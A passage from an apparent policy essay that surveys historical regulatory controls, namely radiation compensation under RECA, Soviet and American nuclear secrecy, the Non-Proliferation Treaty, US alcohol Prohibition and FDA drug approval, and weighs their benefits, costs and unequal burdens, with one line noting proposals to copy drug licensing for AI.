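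Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA) in 1990. It offered people with certain diseases $100,000 if they were uranium miners and $50,000 if they were downwinders. Claimants must prove that they have a listed disease and spent long enough in a listed place or job, but not that radiation caused their illness (Justice Department guide, *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act*, 2014, updated October 2026).

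Miners had difficulty qualifying because the original law required evidence of a high cumulative exposure, and higher still for smokers, which ACHRE thought had little scientific basis. Many Navajo families also lacked the work records and marriage certificates that the government wanted. Congress relaxed the exposure rule in 2000. Even so, the Justice Department's *Awards to Date 02/26/2026* (2026) records that under the law before July 2025, officials approved 84 percent of the downwinder claims they decided but only 62 percent of the miners'. In all, the government paid $2.74 billion on 42,592 claims under that law.

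RECA closed to new claims in June 2024 because Congress had not renewed it. Congress revived and expanded it in July 2025. Downwinders now receive $100,000, and the covered area includes all of Utah, Idaho and New Mexico. People who lived near the first atomic test, in New Mexico in 1945, qualified only after eighty years. Uranium workers employed as late as 1990 can now claim, as can people who lived near certain waste sites in Missouri, Kentucky, Tennessee and Alaska.

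By 17 November 2026 the government had received over 67,000 claims under the revived law, approved over 14,000 and awarded more than $1 billion, according to the Justice Department (2026). Few of the new claims come from uranium workers. Cold War Patriots (2026), an organisation for former nuclear workers, counted only 211 such claims by mid-January, although thousands had been expected. Based on the Congressional Research Service's figures, there were about 1,500 by late August. Some eligible people must have died, and others may not have heard that the law had changed.

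The programme will end again on 31 December 2027 unless Congress acts. The areas it covers still do not match the science very well. The National Cancer Institute found some of the highest average thyroid doses in rural Montana, which RECA does not cover. RECA also excludes Guam, which lies downwind of the Pacific tests. *A Major New RECA Expansion Bill Is Here* (Obee, 2026) reports that the island's delegate to Congress introduced a bill in August 2026 to expand the programme. The payments do not rise with inflation, and $100,000 in 1990 would be worth about $250,000 today.

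### What dictatorship added

The Soviet Union made its first plutonium at Mayak, a complex in the southern Urals that did not appear on maps. From 1949 to 1956 Mayak released radioactive waste into the Techa River, where villagers, many of them Tatars and Bashkirs, drank, fished and watered their cattle. The authorities eventually moved about 7,500 people away from the river. Doctors examined the villagers for decades without saying what they were looking for. Later studies attribute a few percent of the villagers' deaths from solid cancers, and a much larger share of their deaths from leukaemia, to radiation.

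On 29 September 1957 the cooling of a waste tank at Mayak failed and the tank exploded, an accident now named after the nearby town of Kyshtym. The plume contaminated an area where about 270,000 people lived. A regional newspaper explained the glow in the sky as the northern lights, and most of the people who were evacuated never learned why they had to leave. Soldiers moved about 1,100 people out of the nearest villages within two weeks, but it took nearly two years to move some 9,000 more.

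Eleven days after Kyshtym, a reactor at Windscale that made plutonium for Britain's bombs caught fire. The British government was also secretive, and withheld the full inquiry report for thirty years. But the public knew about the fire within a day or so, and officials soon stopped the sale of milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland. People living near the Nevada test site had needed the same measure, a few weeks without local milk. Much of the difference probably came from Britain's newspapers and local farmers, whom the government could not easily silence.

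The United States falls somewhere between the two. Like the Soviet Union, it studied people without warning them and put the danger on remote and often minority communities. In December 1949 its plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, released a large cloud of iodine-131 as an experiment, and the public found out only in 1986. But Hueper kept his job, the miners and downwinders could at least sue, and Congress held public hearings on fallout as early as 1957. The Soviet government admitted to the Kyshtym accident only in 1989, although the exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev had described it in a British magazine in 1976. Russia passed a compensation law in 1993, after the Soviet state had collapsed but just three years after the American law.

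American secrecy also helped to hide the Soviet accident. The Central Intelligence Agency had reports of it by about 1960 but released them only in 1977, in response to a Freedom of Information Act request.

Uranium miners in East Germany, a dictatorship, got protection from radon about a decade before the United States had an enforceable federal standard. The Wismut company, which mined uranium there for the Soviet bomb, gave its miners no radiation protection until 1955, but ventilation then cut radon levels sharply within three years, according to *Updated risk models for lung cancer due to radon exposure*. A great many miners still died because of conditions in the early years. *Radon and risk of extrapulmonary cancers* records 2,999 lung cancer deaths between 1960 and 2003 among 57,199 Wismut workers, though some of those who died would have developed the disease anyway.

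Secrecy alone seems to have been enough for people to be harmed without warning. Dictatorship mainly made the exposures larger and removed the ways people might have found out and complained.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

A control that keeps nuclear weapons from spreading could greatly benefit even the people it treats unfairly, since a nuclear war would kill them too. American secrecy did not stop the spread for long. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, helped by spies inside the Manhattan Project. The more serious attempt was the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968, took effect in 1970 and now has about 190 members.

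The treaty sets different rules for two groups of members. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 and may keep them. Every other member promises never to acquire any and must let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that none of its nuclear material has gone missing. In return, these members may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. The five don't have to accept the same inspections. Any member can leave on three months' notice, but an amendment needs the consent of all five, so the other members can't make the terms equal by outvoting them.

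In 1963 President Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined, cheated and announced its withdrawal in 2003. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined in 1991. Six states got the bomb in the 25 years before the treaty took effect, and only four more have in the 56 years since, although the technology has become much easier to master.

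Scholars dispute how much of this the treaty caused. Kennedy's figure is a poor benchmark, because he was describing a possibility while arguing for a ban on nuclear tests. Many of the countries on such lists could have built a bomb but had no strong wish to. Jacques Hymans argues in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006) that few leaders have ever really wanted one. If so, joining the treaty may have been easy for states that would have gone without a bomb anyway, which is Geddes's selection problem in another form.

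American power may also explain why some countries did not build nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and Taiwan and South Korea gave up secret programmes under heavy American pressure. Taiwan had pursued its programme even though it already belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address the selection problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how inclined each state was to join such agreements and compared states with similar inclinations. Members were still considerably less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. However, this method can adjust only for measured differences, so it cannot account for a leader's private wish for a bomb.

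The rival explanations also overlap, because inspections gave the United States evidence to act on and the treaty gave it a legal basis for its pressure. The treaty probably kept a few countries, perhaps several, from becoming nuclear powers, but certainly not all sixteen that make up the difference between Kennedy's upper figure of 25 and today's nine.

Inspections have had a mixed record. Iraq was able to run a secret weapons programme in the 1980s, while it was a treaty member under regular inspection, because inspectors looked mainly at sites governments had declared. The IAEA introduced wider inspection powers in 1997, but states can choose whether to accept them. In early 2003 inspectors in Iraq reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, citing the danger of Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians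 died violently in the years that followed. The invasion had other motives and the treaty did not authorise it, but fear of proliferation helped to win support for it.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty was in poor condition at the start of 2026. Its members had failed to agree on a final document at the previous two review conferences, in 2015 and 2022. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection duties. Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the inspectors. By the end of the year, the inspectors could not say where Iran's most highly enriched uranium was.

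The five nuclear powers have also done little lately to keep their side of the bargain. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces expired in February 2026, and China is enlarging its arsenal. Many states without nuclear weapons have signed a 2017 treaty that bans the weapons outright, but none of the nine states that have them has joined.

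## Alcohol prohibition in the United States

National Prohibition, which lasted from 1920 to 1933, took away something that millions of Americans consumed every week, whereas states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave up a weapon that few of their leaders may have wanted. Prohibition began with wide democratic support. Congress proposed the Eighteenth Amendment in December 1917, three quarters of the states had ratified it by January 1919, and eventually all but Connecticut and Rhode Island did.

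The campaigners wanted to protect families from the harm that drinking caused. Most wives and children depended on a man's wage, and a man who drank heavily in the saloon on payday was more likely to come home violent. In the Carnegie Council's *The Crack-Up* (2019), the historian Lisa McGirr explains that earlier temperance reformers had asked people to pledge not to drink, but by the early twentieth century the movement wanted to stop other people from drinking, especially the working-class immigrants who filled the city saloons. The First World War then made grain scarce and turned opinion against brewers, many of whom were of German descent.

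### What stayed legal

The Eighteenth Amendment banned making, selling, transporting, importing and exporting "intoxicating liquors" for drinking. Congress settled the details in the *Volstead Act* (1920), which it passed in October 1919 over President Wilson's veto. The Act covered any drink with at least 0.5 percent alcohol, so it banned even weak beer. Drinking was never a federal crime.

People could keep lawfully acquired liquor at home for themselves, their families and their guests. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Prohibition in the Federal Courts*, those who could afford it stocked up before the ban took effect. A labourer who bought his beer by the glass could not afford to do this and had nowhere to store the liquor. The Act also barred search warrants for private homes unless somebody was selling liquor there illegally or using part of the building for business. A family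 who lived behind their shop therefore had less protection from a search than a banker in a private house.

Doctors with a permit could prescribe each patient up to a pint of spirits every ten days. This helped people who could pay a doctor and a pharmacist. In 1921 Congress banned prescriptions for beer but still allowed them for whiskey. Priests, ministers and rabbis could obtain wine for religious use.

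The medical exemption also made some people very rich. George Remus, a Chicago lawyer, set up a pharmaceutical business and bought several distilleries, which let him legally hold whiskey for medicinal use. He then had his own shipments hijacked and sold the whiskey illegally, bribing police and other officials to leave him alone. He earned tens of millions of dollars before he went to prison.

One exemption did help poorer households. Congress let people ferment fruit juice into cider and wine at home, over the objections of the Anti-Saloon League, the main lobby for Prohibition, according to the reference entry *National Prohibition Act (1919)*. This suited farmers with orchards and Italian families who already made wine, but the law did not allow home-brewed beer. The maximum fine for a first offence of making or selling liquor was $1,000, about two thirds of a typical family's yearly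 income.

### How much people drank

There are no published figures for bootleg alcohol sales, so economists have had to estimate consumption indirectly. Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, used statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime that tend to rise and fall with drinking, such as cirrhosis deaths and drunkenness arrests. They measured how closely these had tracked recorded consumption when alcohol was legal, then used that relationship to estimate consumption during the ban. They estimated that drinking fell at first to about 30 percent of its earlier level, then recovered to 60 or 70 percent within several years.

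Each of these measures has faults. Arrests depend on how strict the police are, cirrhosis takes years to develop, and poisonous liquor can raise the number of deaths even when people drink less. Miron (1999) later concluded in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* that Prohibition had only a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. One possible explanation he gives is that illegal sellers avoided taxes and regulations, so prices may not have risen much. Others think prices rose at least fivefold.

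*Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2020) reports that recorded alcohol consumption in 1934, the first full year after repeal, was 37 percent of its 1910 peak. It did not pass that peak until the 1970s. The 1934 figure probably exaggerates Prohibition's effect, because it omits sales by bootleggers still in business and because the Depression had left people with less to spend. Even so, the evidence best fits a large initial fall in consumption followed by a partial recovery.

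### Lives saved

In the early years of Prohibition, cirrhosis deaths, hospital admissions for alcoholism and arrests for drunkenness all fell, according to *The Creation of the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism*. Cirrhosis had already begun to decline before 1920, so the ban doesn't explain the whole decline. Dills and Miron's *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* attributes a reduction in cirrhosis of about 10 to 20 percent to national Prohibition and almost none to the earlier state bans.

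The most striking evidence that Prohibition had a benefit comes from infant deaths after it was repealed. After 1933 some states allowed alcohol everywhere, some stayed dry and others let each county vote. *Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2017) compares nearby counties that had different rules. It uses 683 groups of three counties. In each group, one county allowed alcohol sales, one stayed dry but had a neighbour that allowed them, and one was dry with only dry neighbours. The paper compares infant deaths within each group from 1933 to 1939, which removes the effect of anything that changed across the whole area, such as a bad harvest. It also adjusts for differences in income, hospitals and relief spending.

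Relative to dry counties with only dry neighbours, infant mortality rose by 4.0 percent (2.4 deaths per 1,000 births) in counties that allowed alcohol sales, and by 4.7 percent (2.8 deaths) in dry counties with a neighbour that allowed them. Voting to stay dry therefore gave little protection if people could drive over the county line for a drink. Infant mortality was falling nationally at the time, from 60 deaths per 1,000 births in 1934 to 50 in 1939, so repeal slowed the decline.

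Applied to the whole country, these rates imply 26,960 extra infant deaths in six years. That total is less certain than the county comparison, because the sample included only 1,301 of the roughly 3,000 American counties, and all the groups came from areas where some counties stayed dry. Jacks and his co-authors argue that repeal should have had the least effect in places where many people had kept drinking during the ban. If so, the effect in New York or Chicago was probably smaller than in the sample, and the national total is too high.

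No one knows how much pregnant women drank, either. Alcohol can harm a baby before birth, but fathers who drank could also have hurt their families by being violent or spending the food money. *Later-Life Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and colleagues) fits the first explanation. It found that people born in the 1930s in states that allowed alcohol had death rates 3.3 percent higher between 1990 and 2004 than those born in dry states. Prohibition probably saved thousands of infants, though few parents could have known it, since the Surgeon General did not warn about drinking in pregnancy until 1981.

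### Poisoned alcohol

Prohibition also killed people who drank poisoned industrial alcohol. Factories still needed alcohol to make products such as paint, and manufacturers added chemicals to make it undrinkable. Bootleggers bought or stole this alcohol and redistilled it to remove the chemicals. In the mid-1920s the federal government responded by requiring much more methanol, a poison that is nearly impossible to distil out. Officials knew that people would drink some of this alcohol. Wayne Wheeler, the Anti-Saloon League's chief lobbyist, argued that anyone who did so was committing suicide.

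Older estimates of deaths from poisoned alcohol range from 1,600 to 11,700 a year. Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka found that when a city allowed alcohol again, its rate of accidental deaths, excluding car accidents, fell by 11.6 percent. This equals 3,277 fewer deaths a year, which they interpret mainly as poisonings. The government's methanol caused only some of these poisonings, because bootleggers also used their own methanol and made impure spirits in crude stills.

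The infant study implies about 4,500 extra infant deaths a year after repeal, so Jacks and colleagues conclude that repeal probably harmed public health on balance. The margin is not large, given the uncertainty in the national infant total. The comparison also leaves out rural adults and people who survived bad liquor with permanent injuries. In 1930 a contaminated ginger extract, which poor men drank as a cheap substitute for whiskey, paralysed tens of thousands of people.

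Neither group of victims had much say in alcohol policy. The infants who died after repeal could not vote, and the people who drank redistilled industrial alcohol were mostly too poor to buy smuggled Scotch.

### Whom the police arrested

The government enforced Prohibition hard against some people, though it is usually pictured as a law that everyone ignored. Federal courts received about 17,000 new criminal cases a year before the First World War. Between 1921 and 1933 they received an average of 75,400 a year, nearly two thirds of them under the Volstead Act. The average number of federal prisoners rose from 3,720 in 1920 to 13,352 in 1933.

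In *The War on Alcohol* (2016), McGirr argues that this enforcement fell disproportionately on Black Americans, immigrants and poor whites. In an interview republished by Bunk, she says the police concentrated on groups they already associated with crime. A review of her book for the Society for U.S. Intellectual History notes that richer offenders could bribe their way out of trouble, while poorer ones went to jail. Gangs often set up in poor immigrant districts, where the police were willing to look away. Residents had to live with the gangs' violence and, when the police did act, with raids.

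Edith Abbott, a social scientist, found at the time that people born abroad were less likely than native-born Americans to be arrested, even for liquor offences. McGirr cites this against prohibitionists such as the Woman's Christian Temperance Union in Indiana, which had claimed that 75 percent of liquor offenders were foreigners. But Abbott's finding also complicates the account above, because it suggests that immigrants as a whole were not arrested more than other people. Both could still be true, since the native-born included Black Americans, poor whites and the immigrants' own children. Lower arrest rates could also hide unfair treatment if immigrants broke the law less often. The case for bias against immigrants is therefore stronger for particular towns than for the country as a whole.

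The Ku Klux Klan, revived in 1915 as a movement hostile to Catholics and immigrants as well as Black Americans, grew quickly after 1920 by promising to clean up towns where the police would not act. In Williamson County, a coal-mining area in Illinois, its members raided immigrants' homes for liquor, at one point as federal deputies, and frightened many families into leaving. Like the London Stationers who searched for illegal presses, they enforced the law for their own reasons. Klansmen in Colorado Springs used the same methods to drive out rival bootleggers and take over the trade.

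Some officials profited directly from convictions. An Ohio law let small villages try liquor cases from anywhere in their county and share the fines with the judge. One village near Cincinnati paid its bills by prosecuting people from the city. A defendant challenged this arrangement, and the Supreme Court ruled it unconstitutional in 1927.

In 1929, however, Congress made a first offence of selling liquor a felony, punishable by up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. It told judges to distinguish between casual offenders and professional bootleggers, but they applied the new penalties strictly. Even some supporters of Prohibition objected, and in 1931 Congress reduced the maximum for minor offences to six months in jail or a $500 fine.

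### The wiretaps in Seattle

Roy Olmstead had been a Seattle policeman until he pleaded guilty to bootlegging in 1920. He then built a smuggling business with at least fifty employees and sales of more than $2 million a year, and he promised payments to the local police. Federal agents could not rely on those police, so they tapped eight telephones in homes and offices and listened for nearly five months. Their notes filled 775 typed pages. The agents had no warrant, and tapping telephones was a crime in Washington State.

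In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions by five votes to four. Chief Justice William Howard Taft reasoned that the Constitution protects people against searches of their homes, papers and belongings, but that the agents had only listened, without entering anyone's house or taking anything. In his view, a person who installs a telephone means to send his voice out of the house.

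Justice Louis Brandeis replied that wiretapping invaded privacy more deeply than opening a letter, because it exposed everyone who called or received a call on the line. He had generally supported Prohibition, but he thought liberty was most at risk from "men of zeal, well-meaning but without understanding". He also predicted that the government would one day be able to read private papers without taking them out of their drawers.

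Wiretapping was so unpopular that the ruling did little for Prohibition enforcement. Congress restricted the practice in 1934, and the Supreme Court later interpreted that law as banning federal agents from wiretapping without a warrant. The Court did not abandon Taft's reading of the Constitution until 1967.

### Why repeal succeeded

Amending the Constitution requires a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress and ratification by three quarters of the states, so thirteen dry states could have kept Prohibition in place indefinitely. Opponents challenged the amendment in court, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1920. In 1928 the Democrats nominated Al Smith, a Catholic who opposed Prohibition and spoke out against the Klan. Immigrants voted for him in great numbers, but Herbert Hoover won easily.

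In 1929 Hoover appointed a commission under George Wickersham, a former attorney general, to study law enforcement. Its final report in 1931 described overwhelmed courts and widespread disobedience. In 1930 more than eight in nine liquor convictions came from guilty pleas, usually in return for light sentences. The commission did not recommend repeal, but it called for so many reforms that many readers concluded the law could not work.

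The Depression was probably the main reason for repeal. Before 1920, alcohol taxes had supplied about 15 percent of all government revenue, and governments now badly needed the money. Some very rich people paid for the repeal campaign because they hoped liquor taxes would replace taxes on their incomes and inheritances. Immigrant communities had been angry about Prohibition for a decade, but they needed a budget crisis and wealthy allies to win the majorities required to amend the Constitution.

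The method of repeal also helped. Congress approved the Twenty-First Amendment in February 1933 and sent it to specially elected state conventions instead of the state legislatures, where rural areas were often overrepresented. As a compromise with dry areas, the amendment let states keep their own bans, and many states let counties or towns decide. The country still had 991 dry counties in 1935. On 5 December 1933, less than ten months after Congress voted, Utah became the thirty-sixth state to ratify.

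### What remained afterwards

Repeal stopped all pending prosecutions under the Volstead Act but left final convictions in place, according to the Constitution Annotated's *Eighteenth Amendment* (2022). Many people therefore stayed in prison for selling alcohol, which shops now sold openly.

Several police powers that courts approved for Prohibition also outlasted it. In *United States v. Lanza* (1922), the Supreme Court let state and federal governments each punish a person for the same act. In *Hester v. United States* (1924), it ruled that the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches does not cover open fields around a house. *Carroll v. United States* (1925) let officers search a car without a warrant if they had probable cause to think it carried liquor. The agents in that case recognised the car of a suspected bootlegger who had promised them whiskey months earlier, and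 it was coming from the direction of Detroit, a centre of smuggling. Police now use the same rule to search cars for drugs and weapons.

McGirr goes further and traces the later federal wars on crime, drugs and terrorism back to Prohibition. The growth of the prison system supports part of this argument. Congress created the Federal Bureau of Prisons in 1930, largely to manage the rising number of prisoners, and imprisonment kept increasing until about 1940. But new federal criminal cases fell from 82,675 to 34,152 in the year of repeal, and exceeded 40,000 only once more before 1971. Federal drug laws were also older than Prohibition, so a war on drugs could have happened without it, though police would have started with fewer powers.

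## Drug approval in the United States

Unlike Prohibition, which banned a product outright, the American system for medicines lets a company sell a new drug once it has satisfied the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and works. Some people want to copy this system for AI. Congress built it in two main steps, each after a disaster.

### The elixir deaths and the 1938 Act

In 1937 a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of one of the first drugs that could cure bacterial infections. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet relative of antifreeze. The company checked the flavour, appearance and smell, but did not test whether the mixture was poisonous, because no law required it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Almost all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists searched for the remaining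 bottles, and they recovered 234 of the 240 gallons. The FDA had legal grounds to seize the medicine only because the word "elixir" on the label falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

A bill to replace the weak drug law of 1906 had been before Congress for five years, according to the FDA's history. FDA Consumer's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981) notes that the bill's supporters and opponents had settled most of their differences by 1937, but Congress had not acted. The deaths led Congress to pass the bill, and President Roosevelt signed it in June 1938. From then on, a company had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

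*The Politics of Policy Analysis* (Seidman, 1977) describes two large gaps in the 1938 Act. A company could start selling a drug after sixty days unless the FDA rejected its application. It could also give unapproved drugs to doctors for "investigational" use, with almost no supervision.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

Thalidomide was a German sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. It stopped babies' arms and legs from growing properly and harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. In September 1960, the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the evidence was poor and repeatedly asked for more, which kept the sixty-day review limit from running out. In late 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to birth defects, and the company withdrew its application.

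| | Was thalidomide on sale? | Known affected births |
| --- | --- | --- |
| West Germany | Yes, 1957–1961 | More than 2,500 |
| Canada | Yes, 1961–1962 | More than 100 |
| United States | No, but doctors gave out trial tablets | 10 to 17 |
| East Germany | No | None known |

The German figure and the higher American one come from WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). Seidman's count of ten covers only women who got the drug from American supplies.

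Canada is probably the best guide to what Kelsey prevented, because Richardson-Merrell sold thalidomide there for about eleven months. The United States had about nine times as many births, so Canada's rate would have meant roughly a thousand affected American babies. West Germany's rate would have meant more than ten thousand, but the drug was sold there for much longer.

The American thalidomide cases arose because companies could supply unapproved drugs to doctors for testing. Richardson-Merrell had distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients, including at least 624 pregnant women. The doctors did not have to tell anyone that the drug was experimental.

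Hooper and Henderson argue in *Two Thalidomide Disasters* (2024) that Kelsey gets too much credit. They think the FDA would eventually have approved thalidomide, and they repeat a former colleague's claim that she caused the delay partly by losing some of the company's papers. That claim is a second-hand recollection, and it omits that in 1961, after reading that the drug had damaged British patients' nerves, Kelsey asked the company to show that it was safe in pregnancy. She did not know about the birth defects, though, and the country was also lucky that news of them arrived from Europe when it did.

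Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years trying to lower drug prices, shorten patents and make companies prove that their drugs worked. Thalidomide gave him the public support he needed, although Congress dropped his main proposals on prices and patents. The 1962 amendments required "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug was effective. Drugs were no longer approved automatically, and the FDA had to approve each one. Companies now needed permission to test drugs on people, and researchers generally had to get patients' consent. Before the Gulf War, the FDA exempted the armed forces from the consent rule so that they could give soldiers certain drugs and vaccines for unapproved uses.

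Hooper and Henderson object that thalidomide was unsafe rather than ineffective, and that the 1938 Act already dealt with unsafe drugs. They are right that the effectiveness rule had little to do with the disaster, but the new controls on human testing directly addressed how thalidomide had reached American women.

The new rules were burdensome. Seidman reports that the company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages to get a drug onto the market in 1938, 12,370 pages for a contraceptive in 1962 and more than 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968.

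### Two ways to be wrong

A licensing agency can approve a harmful or useless product, or it can reject or delay a good one. Statisticians call these Type I and Type II errors. Requiring more proof makes the first error less likely but keeps good products from people for longer.

In a hypothetical example, ten new drugs are ready for sale. Nine of them work, and each would save 500 lives a year. The tenth would kill 2,000 people before anyone noticed. Nobody knows which one is harmful, but two more years of trials would reveal it. The trials would prevent those 2,000 deaths, but 9 × 500 × 2 = 9,000 people would die because the good drugs were delayed. If each good drug saved only 50 lives a year, the delay would lead to 900 deaths, and the trials would be worth it. The delay would cause as many deaths as the trials prevented if each good drug saved about 111 lives a year.

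An official who chose between these options would hear from only one group of families. Relatives of the 2,000 would know which pill was responsible and who had approved it, but the 9,000 would die of a disease they already had, and few of their relatives would ever learn that a treatment had been waiting for approval. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) calls deaths like the 9,000 an "invisible graveyard".

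Congress made the imbalance worse. In the 1970s the FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt complained that he could find no congressional hearing into the agency's failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count. Drug companies, however, were in constant contact with the agency, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader thought they had far more influence than consumer groups.

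### What the 1962 rules cost

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure whether the amendments did more good than harm. He estimated from earlier market trends that without them, companies would have introduced 41 drugs with new active ingredients each year. They actually introduced about 16, according to *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021).

Fewer new drugs would have been a good result if the missing ones were useless. To find out, Peltzman compared demand for new drugs soon after launch with demand four years later, reasoning that doctors would stop prescribing drugs that did not work. Demand for drugs introduced before 1962 had held up fairly well, so he concluded that patients had wasted little money on ineffective drugs. He estimated that the amendments saved patients about $100 million a year but lost them $300–400 million through fewer drugs and less information, plus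 $50 million through weaker competition. By his estimate, the net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions.

The FDA replied at Senate hearings that the decline had started before 1962 and that the number of important new drugs had stayed steady. Peltzman had already allowed for earlier trends, and he later answered that the FDA's list of important drugs was subjective. Senator Gaylord Nelson challenged him to name one valuable drug that Americans lacked. Peltzman said he was not a pharmacologist, but mentioned practolol and oxprenolol, two heart drugs sold in Britain. Practolol was later found to seriously damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975.

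A more serious problem is that Peltzman's test depends on doctors being able to tell whether a drug works. Seidman points out that doctors learn little about this from treating patients without a controlled experiment. The FDA and the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the drugs that entered the market between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 the FDA had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, although doctors had prescribed many of them for years. Peltzman therefore probably underestimated the benefits of the amendments, perhaps by a lot.

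The stricter rules also caused losses. The number of new American drugs fell by 54 percent relative to Britain, which had tightened its own rules less severely after thalidomide. The pharmacologist William Wardell examined individual drugs and found that many useful ones reached British patients first, a delay that became known as the *drug lag*. Regulation's *Rx* (1979) describes a later count by his team, which found that in nine areas of medicine between 1962 and early 1979, three to four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States.

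The FDA told the Senate in 1973 that Americans were missing no important drugs, but one of its senior officials retracted this the following year. The agency had approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, and several of its staff blamed a single official who could block them and thought there were already enough.

The lag later shrank. Since 1992 companies have paid fees towards the cost of reviews, and the FDA has had to meet targets for how quickly it handles applications. Mulligan cites research by Tomas Philipson and colleagues which found that these changes brought large benefits with little loss of safety. The fees also make the agency partly dependent on the industry it regulates.

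### How much proof is enough

Peltzman asked whether the rules as a whole were too strict. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, asked instead how strict they should be for each disease. The usual standard allows a 2.5 percent chance that a drug with no effect will pass its trial by luck. An earlier version of the research, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, sets out the method in detail. It looks for the threshold and trial size that minimise expected harm to patients:

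Expected harm = ½ (αNh + nh) + ½ (βNs + γnNs)

The first half covers a drug that does not work. N is the number of people with the disease, n is the number of trial patients who get the drug, h is the harm from side effects, and α is the chance of approving the drug by mistake. The second half covers a drug that does work. β is the chance of wrongly rejecting it, s is the severity of the disease with existing treatments, and γ is a small number that represents the delay each extra trial patient causes. The two halves have equal weight because a new drug is assumed to have an even chance of working.

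Montazerhodjat and Lo estimated h at 0.07 from national figures on death and disability, and calculated s in the same way. Some of their results:

| Disease | Severity (s) | Best threshold | Patients per group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
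| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The 2019 version gives similar ranges, 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. By this calculation, the FDA's usual standard is much too strict for people with a few months to live and slightly too lax for people with milder diseases.

The exact numbers depend heavily on the assumed chance that a drug works. If a pancreatic cancer drug has a 60 percent chance of working instead of 50, the best threshold rises to 51.2 percent. If the chance is 10 percent, the threshold falls to about 4 percent, which is close to the current rule. Most drugs for pancreatic cancer have failed, so the figure based on a 50 percent chance is probably too high. The general conclusion that deadlier diseases justify weaker proof is much more secure.

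The FDA has moved only partway towards this approach. In January 2026 it issued draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which can take earlier evidence into account, but the first design method in the guidance still calibrates the trial to a Type I error rate (*FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials*, 2026).

### The AIDS activists

The table's threshold for HIV is close to the ordinary standard because good treatments existed by 2010. In the mid-1980s there were none, and most people who developed AIDS died within a couple of years. The FDA approved the first AIDS drug, AZT, in March 1987, which was fast by its standards. But patients knew that other drugs were still in trials, and that they might die before those trials ended.

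People harmed by slow drug approval are usually hard to identify, but people with AIDS were visible, angry and concentrated in a few cities. On 11 October 1988, more than a thousand protesters from the group ACT UP and its allies surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, and police arrested about 175 of them. The protesters wanted access to drugs still being tested and faster decisions on drugs for fatal diseases. Some activists had taught themselves enough pharmacology to argue with the agency's scientists about trial design.

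The activists got most of this. Later that month the FDA announced a quicker procedure for drugs against life-threatening illnesses. Reagan administration officials who favoured deregulation had already been pressing for one, so the activists were only partly responsible. More than 20,000 patients received the drug ddI before its approval in 1991. In 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval, which lets a company rely on an early sign of benefit, such as a blood count, and confirm later that patients live longer or feel better. The agency approved the HIV drug indinavir in 42 days in 1996, and American AIDS deaths fell by more than 40 percent the following year as patients began taking such drugs in combination.

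Faster approval also had drawbacks. A large European trial found in 1993 that starting AZT before symptoms appeared did not help people live longer. Some activists who had wanted faster access to drugs now also wanted to know which ones worked. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, founded by former ACT UP members, asked the FDA not to rush the approval of another drug, saquinavir, without a larger trial.

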